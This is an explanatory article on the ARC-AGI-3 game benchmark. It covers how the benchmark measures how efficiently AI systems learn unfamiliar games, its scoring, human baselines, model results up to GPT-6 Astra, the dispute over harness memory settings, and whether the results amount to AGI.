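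The existing benchmarks provide little evidence on this dispute, because the facts they hide from the model are shallow. A model might have to learn, for example, that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, which is a new fact built from familiar concepts. Optimists should expect a model to remember such facts reliably. So the failures so far count against current memory systems, but they don't show that text can't convey a deeper skill.

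A better test would use a subject that the model can't have seen in training. For example, researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1930, then teach modern physics to two copies of it. They would give one copy textbooks, worked problems and its own notes in context, and train the other's weights on the same material. If the first copy solved hard new problems as well as the second, and kept improving long after its history no longer fit in its context, the sceptics would be wrong. If the first copy could quote the textbooks but stayed at a beginner's level however many problems it worked through, the sceptics would probably be right.

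## How well systems now learn unfamiliar tasks

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions, is the most direct attempt so far to measure how efficiently a machine learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026. The benchmark counts the actions a system needs to beat a game it has never seen, and compares that number with the number people need. At release, no leading language model scored above 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on what the test software let it remember between moves.

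### Why the puzzles became games

The first two versions of ARC, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consisted of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

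In the first public contest, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest entry of 2024 solved 53.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The foundation believes that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly named the colours that ARC's numbers stand for, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its number code.

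Methods that nobody would call generally intelligent can also solve the puzzles. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu and colleagues treated ARC-AGI-1 as the task of turning one image into another, and a small vision network with no training on language solved many of the puzzles. So a high score on static puzzles was weak evidence of general ability, and the foundation wanted a test that was harder to prepare for.

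### What the player sees

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells her what the shapes are or how to win. The prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and after that contains only instructions for submitting a move.

One of the public games, which has the deliberately meaningless name tu93, is a maze with nine levels, guards and moving patrols. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reactions don't help. A new player might press each key once to find out which shape she controls, then walk into something to see whether it blocks her, hurts her or ends the level. The first level of every game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what she has learned, so she has to find her way through the maze while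 dealing with guards and predicting where a patrol will be.

The designers tried to control for prior knowledge, as Chollet had recommended. The games contain no words, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". They also have to differ from each other. The designers consider two games too similar if each takes a 1,000-line program to solve and a single 1,000-line program could solve both.

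Anyone can play 25 of the games, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in them. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its annual contest. The private games are harder and mostly rely on different mechanics.

### Whether people can really solve all of them

The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any skill. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

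The ARC Prize Foundation says people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person does much worse. The results for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) were successful. All ten testers beat the easiest game, but only two of 14 beat one of the hardest. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims that people reliably score over 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's play records that the average tester scored 48%.

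### A score for one level

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The baseline is the median among the testers who completed that level. If four did, the third-best of them sets it. Suppose the baseline is 30 actions and the AI takes 40:

(30/40)² = 0.5625, or 56%

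With 60 actions it would score 25%. With 20 it would score 225%, but the cap reduces this to 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't lift the whole result. A level the AI doesn't finish scores zero, and the foundation stops it after five times the baseline, here 150 actions. (The foundation's paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square, but *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the version above.)

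Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%

The overall score is the average across games. If an AI completes only some of a game's levels, its score for that game can't exceed those levels' share of the total weight, however efficiently it plays them.

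*momom2's shortform*, an internet forum post, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their metric to get a striking result. The criticism is partly fair. The baseline ignores everyone who failed a level, so if only four of ten testers complete it, seven of the ten do worse than the baseline. Squaring then makes a moderately slow AI look very weak. But the metric alone can't explain the low scores in March. A system that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4%, so models that scored 0.5% must have failed most levels.

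### Six months of results

At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was originally the second-best tester, but the foundation then switched to the median tester and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, which slightly increased the scores and put Claude Opus 4.6 first. The table shows results on the 55 semi-private games, all run with the foundation's own test software. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 4.8 figure comes from Alberto.

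| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at the March release, as rescored in April) | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | 62.7% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol came out, Alberto said that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Models kept improving, and by one of the two ways of scoring its results, Astra had mastered the test by September.

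Developers have since released stronger general-purpose models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index in November and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares Fable 5.2 with its rivals on programming, office work and science. Neither comparison shows how the newer models handle unfamiliar games. Testing them on the foundation's own software would be most informative, because Astra scored 37 points below the maximum there.

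### What a model may remember between moves

The gap between Astra's two scores stems from a dispute over the harness. The foundation's harness shows the model the current grid, and the model replies with an action. The harness keeps the visible reply in the context for later turns but deletes the private reasoning behind it. When OpenAI examined the July results, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the context could hold at most 42 grids, and a game can take hundreds of moves.

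GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, with only its brief notes to help. OpenAI then turned on two settings, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that compacts old context instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 was scored on the harder private games, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

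OpenAI argues that no test measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that discards that reasoning tests the model under conditions few customers encounter.

The foundation wants the same minimal interface for every model, partly to make comparisons fair and partly because it thinks a true AGI would not need special support. It also had evidence that a model's score can reflect the intelligence of the people who designed its harness. Researchers who knew three of the public games built harnesses for those games, and the foundation then tried the harnesses on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

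This evidence counts against harnesses that people build for the games, but not against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no strategy for any game. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts this distinction and considers settings fair if they are open to all customers and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. Using different settings for different companies could still make comparisons uneven, but he finds this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

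The foundation now publishes two results, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both conditions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores and the cost of each run at different levels of reasoning effort:

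| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest without it. The weights were the same in both cases, so in the Standard harness Astra mainly lacked access to its earlier thinking.

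The Standard score measures how well a model learns when it must decide what to write down. It is the right score for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure is 62.7%. The adapter score measures the model together with its developer's memory features. This is closer to the product customers use, and arguably to the human test, since the testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

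Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. In a third harness, which let it write and run code, it built a separate set of tools for each game. For tu93 it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added separate programs for combat and the patrols, and a check that its predictions matched what happened. A model with frozen weights could therefore write the notes and code it needed, at least in these small games.

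### Fewer actions than people

The foundation had expected that even machines able to complete the games would still need far more exploration than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly binary: once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person.

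Astra learned these games from less experience than people did, which is strong evidence against the claim that a trained model always needs more practice than an adult to learn a new skill. This comparison excludes Astra's pretraining, which used far more data than any person takes in during childhood. The ARC-AGI-3 score also counts only actions, so it doesn't show why Astra needed so few. In the earlier example, it would rank Cy and Bo equal, even though Cy needed as little experience as Bo because a developer had built in 90 units of knowledge.

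### Practice on lookalike games

A developer could give a model such knowledge by training it on thousands of invented games in the same style. In its paper, the foundation calls this a form of overfitting that it wants to discount, but keeping the test games secret can't prevent it.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether this happened. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and hasn't explained the jump. The Decoder also cites results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and a rival's Kimi K3. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent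 with training on games of this type, though his test can't identify what data was used.

The foundation attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, but practice could also have contributed. Even heavy practice would have taught the models something fairly general, because the private games share few mechanics with the public ones. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games also learns the next one faster. But practice would make the comparison with the human testers misleading, since the foundation recruited people who had never seen anything about ARC-AGI-3.

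One way to find out would be to test the same models on games that differ increasingly from the format, for example by adding continuous motion, chance events or three dimensions. If Astra's advantage over people shrank quickly, specialised practice would probably explain that advantage. In an anecdote from outside the format, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, beat a daily challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a great deal about the original.

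### The cost of a game

The score counts only the actions a model takes, so considering a thousand possible moves before making one still counts as one action. That suits a measure of practice, but it doesn't show how much computing the model uses in place of practice.

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 a game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78 before bonuses. People completed 42% of their attempts at the public games, so a completed game cost about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus. Astra therefore cost roughly ten times as much as a person. ARC Prize also estimates the electricity a brain uses during one attempt, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent, but that comparison is less useful because a company's prices cover much more than power.

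The difference in price probably won't last. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra did. Astra's runs with the adapter also cost less when it reasoned more, perhaps because it wasted fewer moves.

### What the games leave out

A person finishes each game within half an hour, and a model's notes last only as long as the game. A system could therefore score 100% and remember nothing the next day. Continual Learning Bench tests retention better, but its sequences are also short compared with a job. The foundation could add a simple retention test by having a system play 50 other games before returning to the first.

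The test doesn't measure transfer between games either. Researchers could let a system keep its notes from 49 games and see whether it needed fewer actions on the 50th. They would probably find little benefit, because the designers chose games that have as little in common as possible. A good test of transfer needs tasks whose shared structure is hard to see.

The games leave out physical skill by design, since they pause until the player acts and require no coordination. Astra's results elsewhere suggest that doing well on the games doesn't give a system that skill. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% a few months later, reportedly improving even on tasks it hadn't been trained to do. Language models are therefore also getting better at controlling simulated robots.

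Every game also has fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A new employee, by contrast, has to learn from colleagues who disagree, customers who change their minds, and mistakes that are discovered months later.

### Whether the result amounts to AGI

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation called the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The Next Web reports that Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

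Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had described the test as an alarm for AGI, and Chollet said then that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The foundation says it made clear at launch that mastering the test would not prove AGI, though people who believe AGI has arrived could accuse it of moving the goalposts, and its paper calls the gap between AI and people a moving target. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra matched people's efficiency on one kind of game, but the definition also includes skills as different as plumbing and speaking a second language.

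A system that couldn't learn one of ARC-AGI-3's simple games in 20 minutes therefore clearly lacked something people have, but a system that passes may still lack a great deal. The foundation is now considering how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. Such tests wouldn't necessarily check whether a system still has a skill a month after learning it.
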